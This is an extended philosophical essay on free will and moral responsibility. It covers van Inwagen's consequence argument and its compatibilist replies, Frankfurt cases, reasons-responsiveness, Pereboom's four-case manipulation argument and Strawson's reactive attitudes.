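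Van Inwagen's own repair changes the meaning of N. He calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody is or ever has been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth *might* have been false. The coin is then no counterexample. It might have landed heads if somebody had tossed it, so the truth that it did not land heads is not untouchable. Michael Huemer suggested an equivalent definition, on which N*p* means that *p* is true and would still have been true no matter what anyone did. In *Reply to Huemer on the Consequence Argument* (2002), Beebee accepted that the argument is valid on this reading and disputed only Huemer's defence of its premises.

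Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proves that the repaired rule is valid. Suppose that *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" would both still have been true whatever anyone did. Take any act that any person was able to perform. Had she performed it, both would have been true, so *q* would have been true as well. Since this holds for every such act, *q* would have been true whatever anyone did. The proof relies on little more than the principle that whatever follows logically from what would have been the case would also have been the case. Some logicians doubt that principle for impossible events, but an act that somebody is able to perform is possible. Agglomeration now holds too, which removes the worry about Widerker's single premise.

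The choice of "might" over "would" matters. On a popular alternative reading, a person can render *p* false if she can do something such that, if she had done it, *p* *would* have been false. *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency* (Waldrop 2022) shows that this reading leads to a contradiction in the coin case, given a principle that David Lewis and many other logicians accept: if something actually happens, then whatever might be so if it happened is so. Suppose that Sally could have tossed the coin but didn't. If she had tossed it, it would have landed heads or tails, but she would still have been unable to make it land heads. On the "would" reading, her inability means that the coin might not have landed heads even if she had tossed it. But in the imagined situation she does toss it, so by the principle it does not land heads. By the same reasoning it does not land tails, which contradicts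 the assumption that it lands one or the other. An incompatibilist therefore cannot keep both the "would" reading and the principle.

The "might" reading avoids this, but it is artificial. Hausmann gives the example of Bart, a barber who is able to shave himself and does. Bart counts as able to falsify "2 + 2 = 5", simply because that sentence is false when he shaves. This is harmless in the argument itself, where *H* and *L* are truths, but the premises were appealing largely because they used ordinary words. Everybody agrees that we have no choice about the laws of nature. The repaired premise is that nobody is able to do anything such that, had they done it, a law might have been false. Compatibilists can dispute that without claiming that anyone has power over the laws.

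Van Inwagen has since also revised a version of the argument that needs no rule like Beta. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), he calls a possible world a "might-world" if somebody is able to do something such that, had they done it, that world might have been actual. He assumes that every might-world has the actual laws and is at some time in the same total state as the actual world. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions. So nobody is able to do anything that might have led to a different world, and Ruth was not able to write to the bank.

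Van Inwagen begins his defence of the assumption about the past with Ginet's remark that "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." Suppose Ingrid rejects the assumption. If she names the actual past "Clio", she has to accept that she is able to do something after which she could truthfully say, "Clio is not the actual past." Van Inwagen finds it impossible to believe in such an ability, but he doesn't accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious. The dispute is therefore now about the premises rather than the rule, and David Lewis had already focused on the premises in 1981.

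### Lewis on breaking the laws

Lewis, an American philosopher and a compatibilist, answered van Inwagen in an article called "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" He accepted that if determinism is true and Ruth had written to the bank, then either the laws or the whole past would have been different. The consequence argument, as he saw it, was meant to force compatibilists to credit her with an incredible power, such as breaking a law of nature. He replied by distinguishing two claims:

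- Ruth was able to do something such that, had she done it, a law would have been broken.
- Ruth was able to break a law.

Lewis accepted that if someone whose act was determined had done otherwise, a law of nature would have been broken, but he denied that anyone has the power to break one.

The distinction rests on his theory of what would have happened if something had gone differently. The theory looks to the possible world most like ours in which it did go differently, avoiding large violations of our laws and keeping as much of actual history as possible. Beebee (2003) gives an example in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*. Suppose you stay at your desk for the next half hour. What would have happened if you had been at the pub in ten minutes' time? In one possible world, you sit there for nine minutes and 59.9 seconds, vanish, and reappear in the doorway of the pub. In another, a few extra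 neurons fire after five minutes, you want a beer, and you walk over. The second world departs from actual history sooner, but it is closer to ours because it needs a far smaller miracle.

Likewise, had Ruth written to the bank, a few neurons would have fired differently shortly before she decided, and everything after that would have followed our laws. The different firing would have been a tiny miracle, meaning that it would have broken our laws, though not the slightly different laws of the imagined world. Because the miracle would have come before her act, neither her act nor anything it caused would have broken a law. Throwing a stone faster than light, by contrast, would itself break a law.

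Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, explains that Lewis's reply attacks either Beta or a premise, depending on the sense of "able". If having a choice about the laws means being able to break one, Lewis grants that nobody has such a choice but denies that the conclusion follows. If it means being able to do something such that a law would have been broken, he rejects the premise that nobody has one.

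Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and say that the past would have been different, all the way back to the Big Bang. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says that they would be much richer if they were now dancing on the French Riviera. They mean that they would have needed the money beforehand, not that dancing there would make them rich. Similarly, if Ruth had written to the bank, the past would have been different, but she would not have caused that difference.

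Van Inwagen does not think this removes the oddity. Suppose the past and the laws already settle at five o'clock that Tim will drink a third martini at 7.07. A compatibilist who says Tim is able to stop at two must say that he is able to do something he won't do unless something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen once called this the power to work miracles, and notes that an ability can be miraculous even if the act breaks no law. For example, somebody in Indiana who claimed to be able to be in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now would be claiming a miraculous power.

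He adds a case in which you believe in both determinism and free will, and you have somehow learned that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on the answer begs you to promise to say "No". You feel unable to promise, but your own philosophy implies that you are able to say "No", so why not promise? Nobody can honestly promise to do what they are certain they won't do, even if they are able to do it. A man who knows from long experience that he will accept a third drink shouldn't promise to refuse it, but that doesn't prove he is unable to refuse.

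Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to admit that they believe in such abilities and to argue that they are harmless. Even if the past and the laws entail that a pane of glass will never break, it would break if a brick hit it, and in that case the past and the laws would not have entailed its survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis succeeds in showing that compatibilists need not claim incredible powers. But it also grants that incompatibilists have a simpler account of how the past and the laws limit us, on which we are able to do only what we could do with both unchanged.

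Beebee asks a harder question about what entitles Lewis to accept one of his two claims and deny the other. If laws make events happen, they seem to rule out Ruth's writing to the bank as firmly as a stone's travelling faster than light, since neither can happen unless something occurs that the laws forbid. If laws don't make anything happen, it is easier to believe that she was able to write to the bank, but harder to see why people are unable to break laws. Beebee concludes that no view of laws makes it plausible both that Ruth was able to write and that people are unable to break laws.

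### Laws as summaries

Some compatibilists accept that second view of laws and base their reply on it. On this "Humean" view, named after Hume, laws are patterns in what happens and don't make anything happen. In Lewis's version, which is the best known, the laws are the general statements in whichever summary of all events, past, present and future, best combines simplicity with information.

Beebee and Mele (2002), in *Humean Compatibilism*, imagine that Sam records everything that happens until the world ends, and Pat then searches his list for regularities. Pat finds that the early state of the world, plus a few regularities, entails everything else on the list, so the world was deterministic. The past and the laws together entail that Fred, one of its inhabitants, had toast for breakfast one morning. But on the Humean view, the laws depend partly on what Fred and everybody else went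 on to do, so while Fred was still deciding, nothing that had happened so far guaranteed the toast. If he had eaten cake, the laws would have been slightly different.

Beebee and Mele conclude that there is a sense in which the laws are up to us, so the premise on line 6 is false. On the philosopher David Armstrong's rival view, a law is one property necessitating another. That necessitation is already in place before Fred acts, so he cannot escape it in the same way.

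Beebee and Mele accept a startling consequence of this view. If laws don't limit what people are able to do, then Fred is able, in the same sense, to jump over Manchester Town Hall in a single bound or to move his arm faster than light. To make this easier to accept, they define a more demanding kind of ability. Fred has it for a simple bodily action if he can decide to do it at once and would do it if he decided to. By this standard he is able to raise his arm, but not faster than light, because he would fail even if he decided to.

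This view is the conditional analysis with the missing condition about choosing restored, and it may not handle Danielle's case. For Beebee and Mele, "can decide" means only that the person's past and the truths of logic do not rule out the decision. They suggest that people may be unable to decide to do what they are convinced they cannot do. But if Danielle has never noticed her condition, this restriction doesn't apply to her, and she seems to count as able to pick up the blond puppy. Beebee and Mele leave open whether this kind of ability is enough for acting freely. They also argue that their view shares a problem with libertarianism. If nothing in Fred's past guarantees that he will choose toast, it is hard to explain why his choosing it isn't luck.

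Even philosophers who sympathise with Beebee and Mele's conclusion have found gaps in their argument. Beebee and Mele reason that the fact that Fred will eat toast tomorrow doesn't take away his ability to skip it, and that laws which partly describe such facts don't either. But Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, describe Fred in a taxi, on his way to the only flight that will get him to a conference on time. The airline will cancel the flight, and nothing he can do will change that. This fact about the future does make him unable to arrive on time. A fact about the future leaves our abilities intact when it is up to us, as Fred's breakfast is up to him, so the Humean still has to show that the laws are up to us too.

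Beebee and Mele also find it odd that we would have to wait until the end of the world to learn what Fred was able to do. But Humeans who follow Lewis already accept that whether a vase is breakable depends on the laws, and so partly on the future. Loew and Hüttemann think the conclusion can still be defended on a different basis, namely that the laws hold because of everything that happens, including what people do.

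Some philosophers deny that the Humean view helps. Hetherington, in *So Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, grants that Beebee and Mele have shown the original argument to be unsound for Humeans, but argues that a modified "so-far" version restores its force. *Humean Laws, Humean-law Compatibilism, and the Consequence Argument* argues instead that the argument was never properly aimed at Humean compatibilists, who therefore have no special way of resisting it. The Humean reply also helps only people who accept a Humean view of laws.

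### Abilities as dispositions

Another group of compatibilists tries to explain what an ability is, which the conditional analysis failed to do. Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never leaves its cupboard. To find out whether it is fragile, we hold fixed the properties that would make it break and ask what would happen if somebody dropped it. We don't hold both the past and the laws fixed, because then the answer would always be that the glass stays in the cupboard.

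Vihvelin treats the ability to choose otherwise as a bundle of such dispositions. To apply this to Ruth, we hold fixed the features of her brain and character that enable her to weigh reasons and act on them, and consider a range of situations in which she has stronger reasons to prefer the bank. If she writes to the bank in enough of them, she was able to write to it on Thursday, whether or not determinism is true. The account also gives the right answer about Danielle. The features underlying her choices include the condition that keeps her from wanting to touch blond dogs, so when we hold them fixed, she leaves the blond puppy where it is. This improves on the conditional analysis, which went wrong by considering situations in which she chooses differently because she no longer has the condition.

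The difficulty is that a person can keep a disposition even when something outside her prevents her from using it. Martin was going to kill his friend whatever he decided, because of the chip that scientists had put in his brain. Vihvelin and the others set aside possibilities in which something interferes with how a person's mind works, so they hold that even someone in Martin's position was able to do otherwise. Fischer takes the account to describe the control people have over what they actually do, not the freedom to do something else.

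Sokolov's case raises the same problem, because he keeps his skill on the island but has no piano there. Kittle (2021), in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of ‘Able’ Relevant to Free Will*, points out that almost everyone who thinks free will requires the ability to do otherwise, including Vihvelin, agrees that skill isn't enough and that the person also needs the opportunity. Incompatibilists will say that if the past and the laws entailed that Ruth would write to the hospital, she had the skill to write to the bank but no opportunity.

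Vihvelin's side can answer that without a piano Sokolov would fail however hard he tried, whereas Ruth would have succeeded if she had tried. The incompatibilist will reply that the past and the laws of nature ensured that she didn't try. The two sides disagree about whether the past and the laws deprive people of opportunities as a missing piano does, and comparing abilities with fragility does not settle that question.

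### What each side gives up

With the repaired rule in place, almost every reply to the argument has to reject a premise.

| Who | What they reject | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Slote | That powerlessness passes from the past and the laws to our acts | He must say why it passes from the cards to the result of a poker hand |
| Lewis | That nobody could have acted so that a law would have been false | He must explain why we can do this but can't break a law |
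| Compatibilists who hold the laws constant | That nobody could have acted so that the past would have been different | Any different act would have needed a different history back to the Big Bang |
| Humeans about laws | That the laws are not up to us | They need a disputed theory of laws, and in one sense people can jump over town halls |
| Dispositionalists | That people are able to do only what fits the actual past and laws | They must count a person as able even when something would have stopped her |

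Two further replies avoid the choice. List argues that options exist at the level of persons even if physics allows only one future, although a cross-level version of the consequence argument targets that reply too. Fischer can accept the consequence argument's conclusion, because he doesn't think moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

Incompatibilists keep every premise, but they have a difficulty too. Libertarians among them must hold that determinism is false, and Beebee describes their view as "something of a hostage to scientific fortune". If some of the laws governing brains are deterministic and others are not, whether you are able to raise your hand at a given moment may depend on details that only an extremely knowledgeable scientist could find out. Ruth's belief that she could have written to the bank would then be a guess about the physics of her brain on Thursday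 evening. A compatibilist can tell her that she already knows enough to be sure of it, but must then say that she was able to do something that, given the actual past and laws, was never going to happen.

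## Can you be responsible for an act whose causes lie before your birth?

Owen works at a hospital and has been moving money from a patients' charity fund into his own account. Nobody forced him, he knew whose money it was, and he spent it on a car. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before Owen's birth, together with the laws of nature, entailed every transfer. Does he still deserve blame?

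A compatibilist can answer yes by arguing that Owen was able to leave the money alone, but must then defend that claim against the consequence argument. Since 1969 some of the most influential compatibilists have avoided this dispute by holding that blame depends on how Owen came to do what he did, not on whether he was able to do anything else.

### The controller who never steps in

People who want to escape blame often say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) suggests that such excuses rely on the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act unless they could have done something else. Almost everyone in the debate accepted this principle until the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked it.

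In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt first imagines that Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make Jones do it, but he acts only for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks we should judge him as if nobody had threatened him. An opponent can answer that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt replaces the threat with something Jones can't defy.

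A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against the act. In that case he would hypnotise Jones, or manipulate his brain, so that Jones decided on the act and carried it out. But Jones decides on it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there. The case of Martin, the killer with the unused chip in his brain, is of the same type.

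Frankfurt thinks the old principle is appealing because, when we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we assume that it explains why the person acted. Black's readiness to intervene does not explain why Jones acted. Frankfurt therefore replaces the old principle with one on which a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Without "only", the principle would excuse everybody if determinism is true and rules out alternatives, since everybody would then always act because they could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt's version doesn't excuse Owen if he took the money because he really wanted it.

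But Black's case doesn't justify that last step. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, grants that Frankfurt has shown responsibility doesn't require control, but denies that this reconciles responsibility with determinism. Black removes Jones's alternatives without contributing to what Jones does. If determinism removes Owen's alternatives, it does so through the same causes that produce the theft. An incompatibilist can therefore agree with Frankfurt about Jones and still excuse Owen.

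### How does Black know?

Black must know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Frankfurt suggests that Black could rely on a sign, such as a twitch that has always appeared on Jones's face when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Suppose the twitch means that Jones will refuse, and today there is no twitch. Several incompatibilists, including Carl Ginet and David Widerker, have based a dilemma on this sign.

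If the lack of a twitch guarantees that Jones will go ahead, then something before the decision already determines it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones can still refuse after Black has relaxed, so he has an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt lacks a case of responsibility without alternatives that his opponents must accept.

Frankfurt partly anticipated this. He argued that any plausible view of decisions allows them to have causally linked earlier and later phases, and that nothing need have determined the earliest phase. His opponents can then say that Jones had an alternative in that phase. The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call this the "flicker of freedom" reply, on which Jones keeps at least a thin alternative because he could either give the sign or not. But a sign such as a twitch is involuntary,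 and it is hard to see how the mere possibility of one could make Jones responsible for, say, a killing.

Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, objects that Ginet makes Jones's responsibility depend on whether he could have prevented the sign, which assumes that responsibility requires alternatives. The objection is fair if the dilemma is meant to prove that principle, but weaker if the dilemma is only meant to show that Frankfurt hasn't refuted it.

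In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb described a case in which Black, who wants a man to steal a car, needs no sign of what the man will decide. Black starts a process in the man's brain that will make him decide at noon to steal the car, unless he decides to do so at noon on his own. The man's own deliberation produces the decision at noon and cuts the other process off. He was bound to decide at noon to steal the car, but nothing determined in advance that he would do so on his own. Critics question whether one process can cut off another in this way.

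According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate has no clear winner. Some compatibilists would rather not rely on Frankfurt's method. Kadri Vihvelin, who explains abilities as dispositions, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories give people who already believe that responsibility requires alternatives no good reason to change their minds.

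### Whose fault is it that the cat died?

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) also connects blame with ability, but he finds the principle that Frankfurt attacked implausible for a reason of his own. In his example, an ambulance driver who has taken methamphetamine forgets the address he has just repeated aloud and drives to the wrong one, and the patient dies. By then the driver is unable to drive to the right address, but he is surely responsible for not getting there, since he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did. Van Inwagen therefore defends the related claim that if something that has happened is a person's fault, then that person was *at some point* able to act otherwise.

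His example is Henry, who promises to feed van Inwagen's cat but accepts an invitation to spend the week with the President at Camp David. The cat starves. The argument runs:

1. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something that Henry did not do and should have done, namely stay at home and feed it.
2. If Henry should have stayed, then "You should stay" was the right answer when he asked for advice.
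3. "You should stay" was the right answer only if Henry was able to stay.
4. So if the cat's death is Henry's fault, he was able to do something that he didn't do.

Van Inwagen supports line 3 with the example of a man who has a couple of hundred dollars and wants to know where to take Alison for dinner tonight. Advising him to take her to the best restaurant in Paris would be useless.

He then adds a neurosurgeon called Nellie, who will reverse Henry's decision if he decides to stay. Henry never does, so Nellie does nothing. Van Inwagen concludes that "You should stay" is no longer the right advice, since Henry is unable to stay, and so it is no longer true that he should have stayed. Many readers will find this hard to believe, because Henry abandons the cat for the same reasons as before, and it seems odd that a stranger who never acts could improve his moral record. Van Inwagen can partly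 answer this objection, because Henry was still able to *decide* to stay and can be at fault for not even doing that.

The disagreement with Frankfurt now depends on whether "should" means the same in advice and in blame. An adviser has to consider what the person can still bring about, but someone who judges Henry afterwards may care only about what his choice showed about him. Van Inwagen replies that if the meanings differed, an advice columnist could be right to tell a reader to do something that a correct moral principle forbids. If he is right, and determinism takes away the ability to act otherwise, then nothing has ever been anybody's fault, not even the Holocaust or the Atlantic slave trade.

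### Wanting the will you have

If alternatives don't make Jones responsible, Frankfurt needs to say what does. In 1971 he proposed an account based on desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. For example, a psychotherapist might want to feel a craving for narcotics, in order to understand a patient, without wanting to take any. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. On this account, she acts of her own free will if her act comes from the will she wants to have.

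Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts whose cravings are irresistible. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to win. When the craving wins instead, he doesn't act of his own free will. The willing addict is happy to be moved by his craving, so he takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desire wins. According to course notes from Pomona College, the wanton's will isn't free either, because he has no such volitions for it to conform to.

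Determinism doesn't prevent Owen from having the will he wants. But suppose he was ashamed of his greed and wished his honesty had been stronger. By Frankfurt's definition, he didn't act of his own free will, yet most people would blame him for giving in. The definition doesn't distinguish a desire Owen couldn't resist from one he could have resisted but didn't.

Gary Watson raised a different problem. If Owen can feel alienated from a first-order desire, he can feel alienated from a second-order desire too, and it is unclear why the second-order desire should count as more his own. The same question arises for third-order desires.

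### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at how an act comes about. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they develop the idea of guidance control, which a person has over an act if it issues from her own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process actually leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or a craving. It is moderately reasons-responsive if it meets two conditions:

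- **Receptivity.** It regularly recognises reasons, in a pattern that makes sense, and some of these are moral reasons.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person recognises that reason and does otherwise because of it.

Reactivity alone would be too weak a test, because someone who would refrain from stealing only for one bizarre reason would pass it. The mechanism must also be the person's *own*, which, according to *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), means that she sees herself as the agent of the behaviour that mechanisms of this kind produce.

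Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism that produced the act, rather than the whole person in their surroundings, because of cases like Black's. While Black is on standby, Jones will do the same thing whatever reasons he has. So they leave Black out and ask what the actual mechanism would have led to if there had been other reasons.

Owen passes the test because he would have left the fund alone if he had heard that the auditors were coming the next day. He also understands that the patients' need for the money is a reason not to take it, although he ignores that reason. He can pass even if he could not have acted differently given the actual past and laws, so he can have guidance control even if determinism is true. An addict fails the test if he recognises the reasons against taking the drug but would take it whatever they were, even with a police officer beside him.

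The two accounts give different verdicts on several people:

| | Acts from the will he wants? | Acts from a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Owen, comfortable with his greed | Yes | Yes |
| Owen, ashamed of his greed | No | Yes |
| Willing addict with an irresistible craving | Yes | No |
| Unwilling addict with an irresistible craving | No | No |
| Unwilling addict who would refuse if a police officer were watching | No | Yes |

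The right-hand column fits ordinary blame better for the ashamed thief. But it looks too harsh on an addict who would refuse the drug only to save his life, because refusing in that one situation is enough to count as reactive. Fischer and Ravizza answer that if a process can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to others. This is plausible for Owen's deliberation but much less plausible for a severe addiction, where the fear of death may move someone when no other reason could.

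### Being the source of what you do

Both accounts judge Owen by what went on in him around the time he acted. They say little about how he came to be like that. Someone who thinks this leaves out the most important thing can argue as follows:

1. To act of your own free will, you must be the ultimate source of what you do.
2. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any act, because conditions that existed before anyone's birth are sufficient for everything people do.
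3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of their own free will.

This argument doesn't involve alternatives, so Frankfurt's stories don't refute it. Compatibilists rarely deny line 2. Most reject line 1 and say that being an ordinary source of an act is enough for responsibility, as when a person acts on her own desires or responds to reasons.

Incompatibilists argue that an ordinary source is not enough for responsibility by describing people who meet every compatibilist condition because their desires have been tampered with. Suppose the drug itself causes the willing addict's second-order desire to want it. He then has the will he wants, but only because the drug made him want that will.

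The best-known version is Derk Pereboom's, which Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out premise by premise. Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White, for selfish reasons, in four different situations:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her, and he wouldn't have done so otherwise.
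2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene in his decision.
3. There are no neuroscientists. Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum selfish much of the time.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

In all four cases Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions. The murder flows from his character, he wants to have the desire that moves him, he is moderately responsive to reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself in light of them. Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next gives a principled explanation of why he would become responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine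 his decision.

Pereboom argues that Plum's lack of responsibility in Cases 1 and 2 does not depend on somebody else using him, because Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed spontaneously, without a designer, did what the neuroscientists do. It also should not matter whether the planner in Case 2 is a team of scientists or God.

### Two ways to answer for Plum

A **hard-line** reply accepts that the cases are alike and denies that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1. Michael McKenna, its leading defender, argues from Case 4 back to Case 1. It isn't obvious that an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world is blameless, so if nothing important changes between the two cases, it isn't obvious that the manipulated Plum is blameless either. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means taking seriously the idea that a man deserves blame for a murder he committed because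 somebody pressed a button.

A **soft-line** reply looks for a relevant difference somewhere in the series. Buckareff argues that there is one in Case 1, because Plum doesn't decide anything there. Buckareff starts from a puzzle about what makes behaviour an intentional action. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire caused the movement, but in the wrong way, so he did not let go intentionally.

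Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions from his brain and then produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The body moves as the person intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff concludes that to act intentionally, a person must not only begin with an intention but also guide the process that follows. In Case 1, Plum starts by intending to make up his mind about White, and then the neuroscientists guide the process to the result they want. In Case 4 nobody takes over, and Buckareff argues that determinism by itself doesn't change who is guiding the process.

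Pereboom has pointed out that bad news can make people more selfish without taking away their agency, as when a fan learns that the home team has lost. Buckareff replies that nobody is steering the fan's deliberation towards a chosen end. That answers the example, but Buckareff's account has more trouble with the machine that formed by chance, which carries out nobody's plan.

The reply also covers only the first case. Buckareff is unsure whether a soft line works for the others and admits that Pereboom could restart the argument from Case 2, though he thinks most of its force comes from Case 1. I think the difficulty for compatibilists lies in Case 2. The programmed Plum deliberates without interference, so if he isn't responsible, the reason must lie in his history, and a compatibilist has to say what is wrong with that history that isn't also wrong with Owen's.

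### Why chance doesn't help

A libertarian can accept Pereboom's verdict on all four cases and conclude that responsibility requires decisions that nothing determines. The worry is that an undetermined decision is just a matter of luck. Van Inwagen named this the *Mind* argument because versions of it had so often appeared in the journal *Mind*.

Suppose that nothing determined Owen's theft. With the same past, laws of nature and thoughts up to the last instant, he might have left the money alone. If we rewound the world to that instant and ran it forward a thousand times, he might take the money in 700 runs and leave it in 300. His character, reasons and effort are the same at the start of every run, so nothing about him explains why he took the money this time instead of leaving it. Owen seems to have no more control over which kind of run he gets than over the decay of a radium atom.

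Libertarians answer that a person can still control an undetermined act. In each of the 700 runs, Owen takes the money because he wants a car, and that reason causes the theft without guaranteeing it. Some add that Owen himself, rather than any event inside him, causes the decision. These replies make it plausible that indeterminism need not reduce his control. But libertarians need to show that it gives him control he would otherwise lack, and he has the same powers in all thousand runs. Van Inwagen, who is a libertarian, has conceded that he cannot explain how free will avoids this problem.

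Compatibilists can worry less about what physics discovers. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer imagines learning that the laws of nature hold with a probability of only 99 per cent. He thinks this should not change our view of ourselves as responsible agents, and he wants a theory with that result. He acknowledges that this does not answer sceptics who doubt that we can have control if indeterminism is true.

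### Galen Strawson and the self-made self

The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody could be ultimately responsible in any kind of world. He gives the argument in an encyclopedia entry that The Information Philosopher reproduces under the title *Galen Strawson on Free Will*:

1. You do what you do, in the situation you are in, because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in certain mental respects.
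3. To be responsible for having your present mental nature, call it N, you must have intentionally brought it about that you have N.
4. To do that intentionally, you must already have had preferences, and so an earlier nature, N−1. You must be responsible for N−1 too.
5. That requires a still earlier nature, N−2, and so on without end.

Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Suppose Owen took a course in his twenties to become less greedy. Heredity and early experience settled both how much he wanted to change and how far he succeeded. If a random event in his brain also played a part, he wasn't responsible for that either. The argument doesn't assume determinism, so both libertarians and compatibilists have to answer it.

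Line 2 is the step to dispute. When Ruth decides whether to blame Owen, she may ask whether he understood what he was doing and whether anyone had threatened him. She wouldn't think to ask whether he had created his own character. A compatibilist can say that this shows what responsibility requires, and that Strawson has set a standard no one could possibly meet. Strawson grants that people are often free in the compatibilist sense, able to choose what they think best given how they are. But he maintains that people also believe in an absolute, "buck-stopping" kind of responsibility, which only a self that had created itself could have.

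### Resentment without a theory

Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, thought both sides misunderstood what blame is. His *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) starts from the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. He calls these reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference others show. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Moral indignation is the corresponding reaction to ill will towards somebody else.

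Strawson identifies two kinds of reason for dropping resentment. Pleas like "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show that the injury didn't express ill will, but we still treat the person as responsible in general. Pleas like "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted" lead us to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see the person as someone to manage, treat or train, and no longer as someone to quarrel or reason with.

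Determinism doesn't give us either kind of reason to excuse people. It doesn't imply that nobody ever acts from ill will, and it can't imply that everyone is abnormal. When we excuse small children, it isn't because causes determine what they do. We gradually come to hold a child responsible as she grows up, though her behaviour is just as subject to the laws of nature as before.

Strawson thinks it is practically inconceivable that human beings would take the objective attitude to everybody, all the time, even if they were convinced of determinism. He adds that if we had the choice, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism wouldn't bear on that. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Pamela Hieronymi notes that interpreters often take Strawson to be relying on a claim about human psychology. On that reading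 his argument is weak, because an attitude we can't give up may still be unjustified. Hieronymi takes his central argument to be that no general thesis could give us a reason to abandon these attitudes.

A sceptic like Pereboom can agree that determinism isn't one of our usual excuses but argue that it should be. We already excuse people whose minds others have "systematically perverted", and the four cases are meant to show that our reason for excusing them also applies to Plum in Case 4. A sceptic also doesn't have to recommend the objective attitude towards everyone. Ruth could stop thinking that Owen deserves to suffer and still be hurt, argue with him and expect an apology.

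### Two purposes of blame

Sceptics like Pereboom reject basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for what one did, apart from any good the blame or praise would do. If Owen has basic desert, it is fitting that Ruth's anger should sting him, even if he is about to leave the country and will never see a charity fund again. Forward-looking blame, by contrast, is justified by what it achieves. The hospital may take away Owen's access to the accounts, make him repay the money and tell him plainly what he has done, in order to protect the patients, change his behaviour and restore trust. This doesn't require that he be the ultimate source of the theft, but it does require that he can respond to reasons, since reproaching someone who can't, such as a sleepwalker, would achieve nothing.

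Strawson's lecture is partly about this division. His "optimists" say determinism is no threat because blame and punishment regulate behaviour in useful ways. His "pessimists" reply that this is the wrong sort of justification, because just punishment must be deserved, and they think desert requires that determinism be false. Strawson thinks the optimists have left out the attitudes that blame expresses, and that restoring these recovers what we mean by desert without "the obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism". McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's position as openly consequentialist, meaning that it justifies our practices partly by their effects. This would put Strawson closer to the optimists than he sounds.

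Libertarians defend basic desert and accept that it depends on the falsity of determinism. Pereboom and Gregg Caruso reject basic desert but keep much of forward-looking responsibility. Many compatibilists who follow Frankfurt or Fischer think that a thief like Owen can deserve blame in the basic sense, and Pereboom's four cases target this view. Other compatibilists claim only that it is useful and fair to hold Owen to account. Plum's case need not undermine that claim, but these compatibilists may then disagree with Pereboom about little more than the word "responsible".

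## Is talk of choices redundant once the physical description is complete?

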